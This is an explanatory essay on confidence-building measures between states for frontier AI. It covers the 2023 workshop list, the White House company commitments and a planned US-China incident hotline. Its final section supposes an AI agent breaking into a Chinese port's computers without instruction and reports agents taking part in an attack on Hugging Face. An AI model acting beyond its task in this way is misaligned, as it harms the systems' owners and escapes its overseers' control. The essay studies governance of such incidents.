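# AI companies as authors of, and parties to, confidence-building measures between states

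## What is a confidence-building measure, and why do companies come into it?

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps, mostly voluntary, that rival states take to make their conduct more predictable to each other. A government may announce a military exercise in advance, let foreign officers watch it, or keep a hotline to the other side's leader. The standard definition, from *Military CBMs* by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), is "planned procedures to prevent hostilities", avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. Most CBMs give each side more information about the other, or a faster way to ask for it, without reducing either side's weapons.

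Diplomats took up the term in the 1970s, and states have since negotiated CBMs for outer space, computer networks and biology. AI is more difficult because the most capable systems, unlike tanks, belong to private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often called frontier AI companies. These firms train foundation models, which learn from very large amounts of data and which users can adapt to many tasks. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) presents the first list of CBMs for such models, which came out of a workshop that OpenAI co-hosted. Companies have entered a practice that states invented for dealing with one another, and it is not obvious what their role is.

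### Three measures and the doubts behind them

The hotline between Washington and Moscow followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the two governments had trouble communicating, according to EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union*. On 20 June 1963 they signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva on a direct link for emergencies. The link, nicknamed the "red phone", was actually a teletype line. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the wire ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit was the backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and each government agreed to keep its own end working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

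The doubt here arises in the middle of a crisis. A leader sees an alarming move and cannot tell whether the rival intended it. President Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, presented the link as a way to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation", and called it a "limited but practical step". Limited is fair: a line lets a leader ask, and does nothing to ensure a truthful answer, or any answer. The two governments did use it, however, including during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, as Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, notes. (Her study, for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, shares its main title with the workshop's list.)

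In Cold War Europe both blocs held large military exercises, and an army gathering for an exercise looks much like an army gathering for an attack. In 1975 the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) adopted measures in Helsinki for situations where governments lacked "clear and timely information" about each other's military activities. Under the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), a state was to tell all the others about any exercise of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The notice gave the exercise's general purpose, the states taking part, the type and strength of the forces, the area and the expected dates. States were to give this notice "upon a voluntary basis".

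A US government paper from the time, now in the Ford Library, described the provisions on notice and observers as "modest but significant" and recorded that the smaller European countries had pressed for them. Darilek (1998) points out that the state holding a manoeuvre was free to decide whether to invite observers. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, reviewed the results in an article for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the CSCE. Between 1975 and 1986, states gave notice of 72 large manoeuvres, and observers attended 47 of them, under narrow restrictions. Richter judges that governments carried out the measures only in a limited and selective way.

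The same states agreed to stricter measures in Stockholm in 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy. They lengthened the notice period to 42 days, lowered the main threshold to 13,000 troops and required states to invite observers to exercises of 17,000 or more. Any state could also demand an inspection on another's territory, though no state had to accept more than three a year. A voluntary exchange of information had become one that other states could check, but this took eleven years and a thaw in relations that the measures themselves had not caused.

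Observation flights have the longest history of the three. President Eisenhower proposed them in 1955, Moscow refused, and George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. States signed the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) only after the Cold War had ended, and it entered into force in 2002. It lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to gather information on military activities that worry them. A government that doubts what is on the ground can look for itself instead of relying on a neighbour's declaration. The flights also put people from both sides in the same aircraft. According to an OSCE account, each flight involves 20 or more people, including teams from the observing and observed countries. The United States withdrew from the treaty in November 2020, according to Wikipedia's *Treaty on Open Skies*.

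According to UNODA's guide, CBMs require a shared wish to avoid escalation, but not equal military strength or a shared assessment of the threat. UNODA also warns that the number of CBMs a state has joined bears no relation to how secure it is.

### The UN's categories and the workshop's

The UN keeps a repository of CBMs from all regions. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* arranges them under five headings:

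- communication and coordination, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises;
- observation and verification, such as observers at manoeuvres and flights over territory;
- military constraints, such as caps on the size of exercises or demilitarised zones;
- training and education, such as exchanges between military academies;
- cooperation and integration, such as joint exercises and crisis centres.

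Shoker and colleagues drew on the UN's list but used four headings: communication and coordination, observation and verification, cooperation and integration, and transparency. They kept three of the UN's five headings, gave transparency its own, and left out training and military constraints. (The UN describes its repository as evolving, so the headings may have differed in mid-2023, but Puscas reports the same five in 2024.) They note that table-top exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, could count as training and education, but they offer no similar substitute for military constraints.

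An industry that helps write its own list of measures has an interest in leaving out constraints, but there is also an innocent explanation for the omission. The workshop paper argues that states rarely limit their own capabilities without some guarantee that their adversaries will do the same, and Puscas finds that constraints have always been less common than transparency or cooperation in multilateral talks. The UN's examples of constraints, such as covering gun barrels, are also hard to apply to language models.

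### What a CBM is not

Three other instruments are easy to confuse with a CBM, especially when companies are involved. They differ mainly in who makes the commitment and to whom.

| Instrument | Who must act | Towards whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building measure | A state | Other states | Notice of a manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops |
| Arms-control limit | A state | Other states | The ceilings on heavy weapons in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) |
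| Domestic regulation | A company, under its own state's law | Its government and the public | The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control exports of military technology |
| Voluntary pledge | A company | A government or the public | The promises on marking AI-generated images and audio that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 |

The CFE Treaty sets limits, while the Open Skies Treaty, from about the same time, is a CBM. An OSCE article explains that the purpose of Open Skies is openness, and that it neither reduces arsenals nor limits what its members may do. It can also help members check whether others are keeping to a limit, so the two kinds of instrument often work together. For AI, a limit would restrict what a company may train or release, or how fast. A transparency measure gives others information but leaves the developer free to build what it likes.

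Some CBMs also restrict what states may do, however. The Stockholm agreement of 1986, which is generally counted as a CBM, barred exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless the state had announced them in its calendar for the second year ahead. That is a restriction, even though a state could satisfy it by announcing the exercise early enough. Puscas sorts CBMs into measures to take (transparency and cooperation) and measures to avoid (constraints), and she counts a measure as a constraint only if it was originally worded as a call for restraint. Under her scheme, a package of CBMs could include a limit on AI development, so leaving such limits out is a choice that the definition does not require.

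Regulation differs from a CBM in a more basic way because, according to Shoker and colleagues, it governs relations between companies and consumers, whereas a CBM addresses risks between states. The arms-export rules in the table fit that description poorly, since their purpose is national security, but they do bind a firm under its own country's law. They can also hinder confidence-building. The rules cover information as well as goods, so many AI developers test their models only on weapons-related information that the rules don't cover, according to the workshop paper.

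Watermarking, which places a detectable signal in AI-generated material, can take several of these forms. Companies pledged something close to it at the White House, and a legislature could require it. It becomes a CBM when a state commits to marking the AI-generated material in its diplomacy, so that a rival can tell a real statement from a synthetic one. The engineering may be the same in every case, but even a sincere pledge by a company creates no obligation to a rival state.

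### What companies know, and what they cannot promise

A government that gave notice of manoeuvres in 1980 was describing troops under its own command, but a government that wanted to reassure a rival about a foundation model would usually be describing a company's property. The company has the model and has run the tests, and it will probably be the first to learn of an accident or misuse. Even the company may know less than one would expect, because a model's abilities are not obvious when training ends and are often discovered only through further testing. Shoker and colleagues report that participants in the 2023 workshop concluded that officials who do not know what exists within their own borders will struggle to give assurances about it.

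Biology offers some evidence that this worry is realistic. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange forms on their laboratories, research programmes and vaccine plants. Few submit them regularly, and Puscas describes how even an honest form can go wrong because national agencies fail to coordinate or officials run short of time. A state may also declare no major change while its biotechnology industry advances. A form that contradicts public knowledge can lower trust instead of raising it. If anything, AI is more exposed to this problem, because a few firms hold so much of the relevant knowledge.

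Outsiders get most of that knowledge through two practices, red teaming and system cards. In red teaming, testers probe a model for dangerous abilities or failures, which for foundation models often requires little background in machine learning. A system card is a document in which the developer reports a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of such tests. Cards appeal to companies because they inform outsiders without giving them the model, but they are less reassuring because outsiders have difficulty checking them. This is partly because, as Shoker and colleagues observe, cards often describe the base model while the public receives a version with added safety training. An unchecked card is worth much less between adversaries, who may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what they have.

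A company's knowledge of its models does not give it the authority to make commitments for a government. The parties to the 1963 hotline were two governments, and only they could promise that a message would reach a head of government. OpenAI or Anthropic can promise how it will test its own models and whom it will tell about an accident, but not how the American armed forces will use a model or that the American government will answer a call. The same limit applies in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts or companies from rival states. Puscas suggests that scientists use such talks to compare methods of incident reporting and red teaming. Participants can speak freely partly because they cannot commit anyone's government.

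It helps to distinguish the roles a company can have. A company acting as an author helps decide which measures appear on a list and how demanding they are. The 2023 list has 23 named authors, ten of whom worked for AI companies, though the paper states that its claims do not represent the views of any author's organisation. A company can also be a funder, which is a weaker and less visible position. Microsoft, for instance, supports UNIDIR's work on AI alongside nine governments, and UNIDIR published the study by Puscas. This acknowledged support shows that Microsoft has an interest in the work, but it is not evidence that the money changed the study's text.

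The implementer does the practical work that a measure requires, such as running a test, writing up an incident or keeping a channel staffed. A formal party makes the commitment in its own name and is accountable if it fails. Shoker and colleagues expect AI companies to do much of the practical work, and the hotline offers a precedent for separating the two roles. The *Memorandum of Understanding* left maintenance to agencies that the two governments would designate and allowed those agencies to settle technical questions between themselves, without making them parties to the agreement. Companies can be formal parties to arrangements with each other or with a government, but all the parties to the hotline, the Helsinki measures and Open Skies were states.

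In outer space, companies have written and carried out something like CBMs without any government having made a commitment to another. States spent years trying to agree on how to implement CBMs there, but the process stalled. Commercial operators, who had satellites to protect, began to define their own best practices, which Puscas calls in effect "unofficial CBMs".

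## Who wrote the first list for frontier AI, and what does it ask of companies?

OpenAI helped to start this work in AI. Its Geopolitics Team hosted the workshop with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, and OpenAI published the proceedings by Shoker and colleagues on its own website on 1 August 2023. When Shoker and colleagues summarised the work for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that September, Sarah Shoker led the Geopolitics Team, and Andrew Reddie, the second author, directed the Berkeley lab, which he had founded. The first two authors are listed in order of contribution and the other 21 alphabetically, so Shoker, an OpenAI employee, contributed most.

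Five of the 23 named authors worked at OpenAI, two at Anthropic, two at Hugging Face (a company that hosts and distributes AI models) and one at Microsoft. Seven came from Berkeley, counting those at its lab. The other six worked at policy institutes: two at the Center for a New American Security, two at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one at the Centre for the Governance of AI and one at the Institute for Security and Technology.

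No named author came from Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The hosts say the participants came from AI labs, government, academia and civil society, yet no named author gives a government affiliation. Some participants chose to stay anonymous, so officials or staff from the missing companies may well have taken part. But as far as outsiders can tell, only Western organisations contributed to a list that is meant to work between rivals.

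### Eight proposals

The paper's abstract lists six measures. Its introduction lists seven, because it separates table-top exercises from red teaming. The paper later adds a proposal on sharing policies and procedures that is in neither list.

| Measure | What the authors propose | Whom they name as the actor | Main weakness they admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | Lines for explaining who or what caused an escalation, and for stating red lines | Competitor states | The other side may not answer |
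| Incident sharing | A database of security incidents involving foundation models, or informal exchanges | Labs, or an international body | Nobody has defined an incident or found a reason for firms to report |
| System cards and similar reports | Published uses, limits and red-teaming results | Nobody in particular; developers by implication | Outsiders can hardly check them |
| Provenance and watermarks | Signals that show where AI-generated content came from | Developers and states | People can tamper with them, and adoption will be uneven |
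| Policies and procedures | Publication of how AI systems are tested, bought and approved | States | None, except that the American model does not satisfy all advocates |
| Collaborative red teaming | Joint probing of models | Labs and governments, with international hosts | Hard to organise where trust is low |
| Table-top exercises | Simulated crises | Mainly states, including through Track II dialogues | Hard to organise where trust is low |
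| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Common tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests | AI labs | Export rules, and blindness to dangers nobody has found yet |

AI makes it harder for a rival to know, after an incident, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The case for hotlines starts from this problem. Shoker and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 civilians. In their account, the ship's Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected this, but the crew kept to the first reading. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, but he didn't share his view because he trusted the system more than himself.

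A hotline would let a government explain such an event before the other side retaliated. The authors acknowledge that it may fail. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers thought the Chinese military saw transparency as a disadvantage, and another thought its officers did not want to give their superiors bad news. The authors conclude that a hotline may work only if both sides already share a view of the risks. Red teaming, table-top exercises and incident reports could supply the evidence for that shared view, and companies hold much of that evidence.

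Aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity already have systems for reporting accidents and near misses. In 2023 there were also public databases of AI incidents, but they drew mostly on journalism. Workshop participants wanted something comparable for international security, perhaps with a focus on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour. They could not agree on what would count as an incident. It might be a new ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, or large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. A developer would probably discover a new ability in its own tests, so reporting it would expose trade secrets. It would probably discover misuse by monitoring its users, so reporting that would expose private data.

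Other industries handle this with anonymised data, non-disclosure agreements and trusted third parties. The authors think some sharing between labs could be as simple as an informal meeting among people who already know each other. At the other extreme, they imagine an international body like the Computer Emergency Response Teams, which deal with cyber incidents. It would need funding and enough staff to check the information it received. An informal meeting is much cheaper, but a foreign government would learn nothing from it unless someone passed the information on.

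The paper complains that many system cards sit on code repositories such as GitHub, where policymakers seldom look, and are in formats that people outside machine learning find difficult. For models in defence, it calls for the cards to cover the risk that operators rely too heavily on the system. It cites the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which a 2021 UN report described as a lethal autonomous weapon deployed in Libya. The description caused a long argument, partly because outsiders find it so hard to tell what the operator decided and what the machine did. A developer's card could at most help explain what the machine did, because the armed forces would have to say how their operators used the system.

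Provenance methods attach a record of origin to a file. The industry coalition C2PA, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, has written specifications for cryptographically protected records that can show which model made a picture and how someone later edited it. A watermark is part of the content itself; in text, it consists of improbable sequences of words that a detector can recognise. Watermarking is the weaker method because paraphrasing can remove the signal from a text, JPEG compression can remove some signals from images, and a forger can add a watermark to authentic material. Forged watermarks are a particular problem for diplomacy, because a government could use them to dismiss genuine evidence as synthetic.

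According to the paper, commercial interests could also hinder this measure. Developers may avoid watermarking images for fear of alienating customers, and small firms may be unable to afford it. Some states also have a reason to hold back, since they prefer technologies that are hard to trace to them.

Companies have the least to do under the proposal on policies and procedures. A state could share its methods for testing AI-enabled systems or publish its minimum standards of performance. If that revealed too much, the state could instead name the officials who must approve a worrying capability, or only define which capabilities need approval. The paper gives as an example a US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, which it credits with some progress in clarity.

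The paper gives two precedents for joint red teaming. In a public exercise at DEF CON 2023, a hacker conference, visitors probed models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. Locked Shields, a cyber-defence exercise hosted by a NATO centre, drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Neither involved adversaries testing each other's systems. Table-top exercises are probably easier for rivals because nobody has to bring a model, and the paper suggests Track II dialogues as one setting for them.

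Dataset and evaluation sharing is the proposal most clearly aimed at companies. Labs would share collections of requests that models refuse because the answers could do harm, for instance in chemistry and biology, so that each lab could test its own models against the same standard. Small labs would gain most, as they cannot hire large groups of outside experts. But a shared collection covers only dangers that someone has already discovered, so it would not help against a new compound that a future model devised. Under the proposal, labs would begin with information that is public but hard to find, since sharing may become riskier as models improve at biochemistry.

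### Labs, governments or both?

Shoker and colleagues write in their abstract that the measures can be implemented "either by AI labs or by relevant government actors". This probably means that labs can carry out some of the measures and governments others, since the passage on hotlines mentions only states and their armed forces as parties. CSET, two of whose researchers co-wrote the paper, announced it as six measures that AI labs could apply, but that description is wrong for a hotline between two governments.

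The ambiguity comes from the paper's definition of CBMs, which is quoted from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Under that definition, CBMs address uncertainties among states but can themselves be "state-to-state or non-governmental". This is reasonable when applied to a meeting of scientists, but it is generous to companies, because a system card could count as a CBM even if no government had promised another anything.

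The paper names observation and verification as one of four headings for its measures, but proposes no separate measure under it. It describes how weapons treaties and Open Skies allow members to check on one another, and notes that such checks depend on the available monitoring technology. For AI, governments have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily. The paper argues that American restrictions on chip exports are unlikely to prevent misuse, given better algorithms and freely available models, and adds that export controls are not necessarily CBMs. Only the passage on provenance suggests that traceable outputs might help one state check whether another was keeping to agreed rules.

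Participants discussed a stronger system in which an international body could oversee compliance. States that accepted monitoring could receive access to testing infrastructure, then data and subsidies for young companies. Two working groups independently brought up an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The authors call the analogy potentially problematic. They also concede that the United States and China, which already have plenty of data, might find the rewards too small, and that intrusive monitoring may be politically impossible in the near term.

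### Why there are no limits on development

The paper leaves out limits on development without saying so, and the reasons have to be inferred from its discussion of how states behave. One is that states are reluctant to limit themselves without a guarantee about what their adversaries will do. As evidence, the paper cites France's Defence Ethics Committee, which in 2021 advised continued research into autonomy in weapons, partly so that France could counter autonomy in an enemy's weapons.

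This is a sound point about weapons that a state orders for its own forces. A limit on frontier AI would bind a company first, and the authors do not discuss whether companies would resist it, or whether a government might accept limits on its companies that it would refuse for its army. The reasoning also depends on the lack of a guarantee. Verification is meant to provide one, so a group that saw this lack as the obstacle had good reason to propose ways of checking.

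Their other reason rests on a distinction between a model's capabilities, such as explaining nuclear physics, and its safety mitigations, such as refusing to give details for building a bomb. Developers can improve capabilities without improving mitigations, so Shoker and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate on safety while keeping research into performance to themselves. They call this an unintended silver lining and say it explains why commercial labs are often willing to release safety research. This is an unusually candid description of companies' motives, and it gives some support to the charge that such lists favour measures that require little of their authors.

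The two kinds of research may be hard to separate. The original authors say that red teaming a foundation model often means discovering what it can do, so a rival who sees the results learns about its performance. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), who include four of the original authors, argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that tests can show a model's abilities with less risk of revealing how its developer built it. This claim is narrower than the one in the proceedings and easier to defend, but the tests would still show a rival how strong the model is.

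Later work by others who wrote the list has been more cautious. Miles Brundage, one of the OpenAI authors, wrote in *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) that safety and competition are "deeply intertwined" in practice. The article compares the problem to nuclear technology, where the superpowers competed and cooperated at once. Robert Trager, who represented the Centre for the Governance of AI among the 23, co-wrote *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines how far joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It finds that research into verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. If so, only some safety work is safe to share, and one of the better candidates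 is verification, for which the 2023 group proposed no measure.

Neither reason explains well why the list omits delaying a release, which a lab can do without any state limiting itself and without publishing any research. Shoker and colleagues mention delaying a model until its safeguards are good enough when they describe what labs were already doing about safety, along with system cards and the open release of evaluations and provenance research. Their list of CBMs includes versions of all of these except delay. One possible explanation is that a delay costs the company sales. Another is that a rival cannot easily see a delay, or tell whether the developer is waiting for safety reasons or because the product does not work yet.

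The paper excludes cyber risks on the grounds, given in a footnote, that the subject deserved its own forum. Legal experts had written the Tallinn Manuals on international law and cyber operations, NATO had made announcements about what counts as cyber war, and a UN expert group was working on norms for states. The paper does not apply the exclusion strictly, since two of the precedents it draws on, emergency response teams and Locked Shields, come from cybersecurity. It also suggests adding foundation models to Locked Shields to explore cyber vulnerabilities. Because of the exclusion, a developer whose model could find and exploit software flaws would get no specific advice from the list on what to tell a foreign government.

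### The promises at the White House

Shoker and colleagues note in their conclusion that some of their suggestions were already being developed as consumer protections. They thought much of the remaining work would be to persuade companies and governments that the same practices were good for international security. For those measures, the group was asking companies to use existing work for a second purpose.

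Some of that work had just become public policy. On 21 July 2023, eleven days before the proceedings appeared, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from an American privacy group, names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight of the workshop paper's ten company authors worked for three of these companies. Google and Meta also signed, though neither had a named author at the workshop. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

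The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments in eight points, four of which closely resemble items on the workshop's list.

| What the companies promised | Closest workshop measure | How the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| To red-team models, inside and outside the company, for biological, chemical, cyber and other risks | Collaborative red teaming | Each company tests its own models and chooses the outsiders |
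| To work towards sharing information on dangerous abilities and on attempts to get round safeguards | Incident sharing | The companies would use a common forum and deal with governments "as appropriate" |
| To protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that make a model work | None | |
| To reward outsiders who find and report flaws | None, though it serves a similar purpose to red teaming | |
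| To mark AI-generated audio and images | Provenance and watermarks | The promise leaves out text and does not cover states' diplomacy |
| To publish reports on abilities, limits and safety tests | System cards | Companies may withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose |
| To research bias, privacy and other societal risks | None | |
| To build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | None | |

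So companies had accepted about half of the workshop's proposals, in some form, before the workshop paper came out. The rest were mostly work for states: hotlines, table-top exercises and the publication of military procedures. Dataset sharing falls between the two groups, because the companies' promise to share best practices could include it but did not require it.

We cannot tell from the overlap who influenced whom. Shoker and colleagues cite the companies' commitments when they discuss watermarking, so they knew of them by the time they finished the text. They also say that their advice on red teaming matched an earlier White House announcement by coincidence. The same few companies took part in both efforts, so shared ideas are unsurprising.

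Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were already out, so companies could keep selling them without further tests. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the administration called them a first step towards binding obligations. According to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023), some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but nobody had said who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

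None of the eight points in the White House text limits what a company may train. The preamble includes a duty to make sure products are safe before public release, but no commitment describes a test result that would stop a release. The workshop's list has no such limits either. An elected government had a large part in the White House text, so the lack of limits there is some evidence that company involvement is not the only reason the workshop's list has none. The evidence is weak, however, because the administration also needed the companies to agree.

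The two texts differ most in whom they are meant to reassure. The administration addressed Americans and planned to work on an international code of conduct with "allies and partners". A Chinese official could read the published reports, but the commitments give a rival government no information that it could ask for or check.

### How much did the companies shape the list?

Company staff did much of the hosting and writing, and OpenAI already followed some of the practices the list recommends. The paper cites OpenAI's GPT-4 system card as an example of public disclosure, and its published evaluations as an example of openness about safety research. The OpenAI contributors may have recommended these practices partly because they knew them well.

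It is much harder to infer control over the content from this. Thirteen authors worked elsewhere, several of them at security institutes, and they put their names to the same text. The paper also notes weaknesses in almost every measure, including those that companies would find easiest, so it does not read like an advertisement. It recommends watermarks even though it acknowledges that developers may not want them.

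The proceedings don't record who proposed each measure, what the working groups rejected or whether anyone argued for limits, which could settle the matter. The anonymous participants could have strengthened the companies' side or balanced it. The acknowledgements thank four readers and mention no funder. The list is also poor evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic wanted as a company, given the authors' disclaimer about their employers' views, and neither company promised to carry it out. A list for the same models from a similar group without company staff would be a useful comparison. The UN's repository, which includes military constraints, is not quite comparable because states developed those measures for troops and weapons.

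Shoker and Alan Hickey still worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2024 article with Reddie and Leah Walker of Berkeley. In it, the four distinguish additive CBMs, in which states take up new practices, from restrictive ones, in which states limit behaviour or capabilities. Though aware of restrictive measures, they chose to argue for red teaming and evaluations. They reason that testing should come first, because states are very unlikely to accept a new code of conduct without a scientific baseline, and without testing each state could bluff about its capabilities.

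They also argue that CBMs for military AI need new participants, including frontier labs, academics and civil society. The labs are needed because it is hard to test a model without its developer's cooperation. Taking part also benefits the labs, because they can help decide what the tests are for. They acknowledge that the tests give only a partial view, because people cannot prompt a very large model often enough to find everything it can do. They also worry about public funding. A figure of $10 million had been suggested for AI safety work at the American standards agency NIST, while the British government had given its AI Safety Institute £100 million. A government that cannot pay its own testers will have to depend more on the companies' results.

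### Shoker and Brundage since leaving OpenAI

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years, most recently as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, according to his AI Frontiers author page, *Miles Brundage*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. The Obsolete Newsletter's *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* reported that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI readiness team at the time.

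Brundage still supports CBMs. In their 2025 article, he and Werner want the Pentagon to explore using them to back the Political Declaration on military AI, an American-led statement that 58 countries had endorsed. But they go further than the 2023 group on verification. They write that the United States and China will have to agree on how each can verify the other's commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They cite the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked on ways to check nuclear treaties. Tracking computing power would involve monitoring inside companies' data centres, which a system card does not.

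Brundage has also become more critical of the companies. He contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume published by the American research organisation RAND. The editors summarise his argument as a warning that rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, which he thinks is already visible in the commercial sector. He calls for baseline standards, verification and incentives. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he says he learned at OpenAI that companies "kind of write their own rules", because nobody forces them to work with outside experts. He now has an institute that campaigns for audits, so he too has an interest in the outcome. But he is drawing on experience, and the 2023 list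 left companies in much the position he describes, publishing results that others would have to trust.

Shoker left in June 2025 after leading the Geopolitics Team for about three years. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, a February 2026 essay written during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses, she writes that frontier companies have no coherent policies on the subject. She thinks they keep the wording vague and change it often so that their leaders can preserve "optionality". She saw this firsthand as a researcher whom OpenAI often asked for feedback on its policies, though she says the essay draws only on public reporting.

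Shoker recalls that OpenAI banned all military use when she joined in 2021, then replaced the complete ban in 2024 with language that was short on specifics. By February 2026, Bloomberg had reported that an American military trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's models. The company replied that any such use had to comply with its policy. Shoker thinks this settled little, because compliance depends on whether a tool that turns spoken commands into digital ones counts as part of a weapon. She makes a similar point about Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because the technology was not yet reliable enough, a commitment that may change when the models improve.

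Her essay does not describe the workshop, so it is not evidence that OpenAI steered the list, but it is relevant to one of the list's assumptions. In 2023 she and her co-authors praised CBMs for being easy to modify and discard, because states are more willing to try a measure they can abandon. When a company can change its policy just as easily, a foreign government has to ask how long the assurance will last, and the company's own staff may be unable to answer.

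## What would a company do in a hotline between governments?

In the 2023 list, only states and their armed forces take part in a hotline. But after an accident with a commercial AI model, officials can pass on only what the company's engineers tell them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for AI incidents, so the company's role is now a practical question.

### From the company's engineers to the other government

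Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks online with little supervision, and one of them gets into a Chinese port's computers without being told to. Before Beijing can hear about this from Washington, the company has to notice the intrusion, trace it to its own model, decide it is serious enough to report, and find the right American official. The official then has to pass the message on, and somebody in Beijing has to receive and believe it.

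The company may not notice the break-in. Agents can work in large numbers. Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If the port's own staff notice first, they will know that someone has broken in but will have to guess who did it and why.

A company can trace the intrusion most easily if it runs its models on its own servers and keeps records of what they do. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their best models this way. Many Chinese developers publish theirs instead, so anyone can run a copy, and the developer has no record of what that copy does. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, complaining that such models "can be imported anywhere in the world". If a stranger's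 copy of Kimi attacked an American hospital, its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, would probably learn of the attack only from outside reports. A channel that relied on company records might therefore carry more American admissions than Chinese ones, and officials could mistake the imbalance for a difference in conduct.

The company must judge whether an event is worth reporting, and it has an interest in the answer because a report could bring lawsuits, an investigation or lost customers. Participants in the 2023 workshop could not agree on what counts as an incident, and without a definition a cautious legal department can usually find a reason to wait. A company that feared punishment for silence might instead report every odd test result, and officials who had received fifty trivial notices might be slow to read the next one.

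Once the company has told its government, officials decide whether to pass the news on. They may hold it back because it is embarrassing, because an intelligence agency wants to study the access first, or because trade talks are at a delicate point. They may also disagree among themselves. The American and Chinese militaries have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, a much more familiar subject than AI. Progress has been slow amid differing views within the American administration, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

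The other government may not answer the hotline. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts when American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. If a Chinese official did answer a call about the port, he would hear that a private firm's software had broken in by mistake, which is also what a government that had ordered the intrusion would say.

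The American government has been reluctant to treat a rival's companies as separate from their state. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. The agencies said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", which Beijing rejected as groundless. A Chinese official could likewise doubt that OpenAI is separate from the American government.

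A company may be able to help most at this last step, by producing records of what the agent did, showing when its staff shut the agent down and letting outside investigators in. Unlike a bare denial from Washington, this gives the other government something to check. However, the records come from an interested party, and a complete set might reveal how the model works or how to repeat the intrusion. The company and its government would therefore both want to edit the records, which would make them easier to doubt.

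### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The idea of a channel predates the Trump administration's interest in it. According to the Los Angeles Times, American and Chinese leaders discussed a "red phone" for AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. Their officials followed up in Geneva in 2024, where the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Later that year, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

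In May 2026 officials told the newspaper that they were exploring an emergency channel again because Anthropic's new model Mythos, which people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon, had alarmed both governments. Anthropic took no part in these talks, as far as the public record shows, but its model had given both governments a reason to hold them. A senior American official said at the time that the form of the channel was "yet to be determined".

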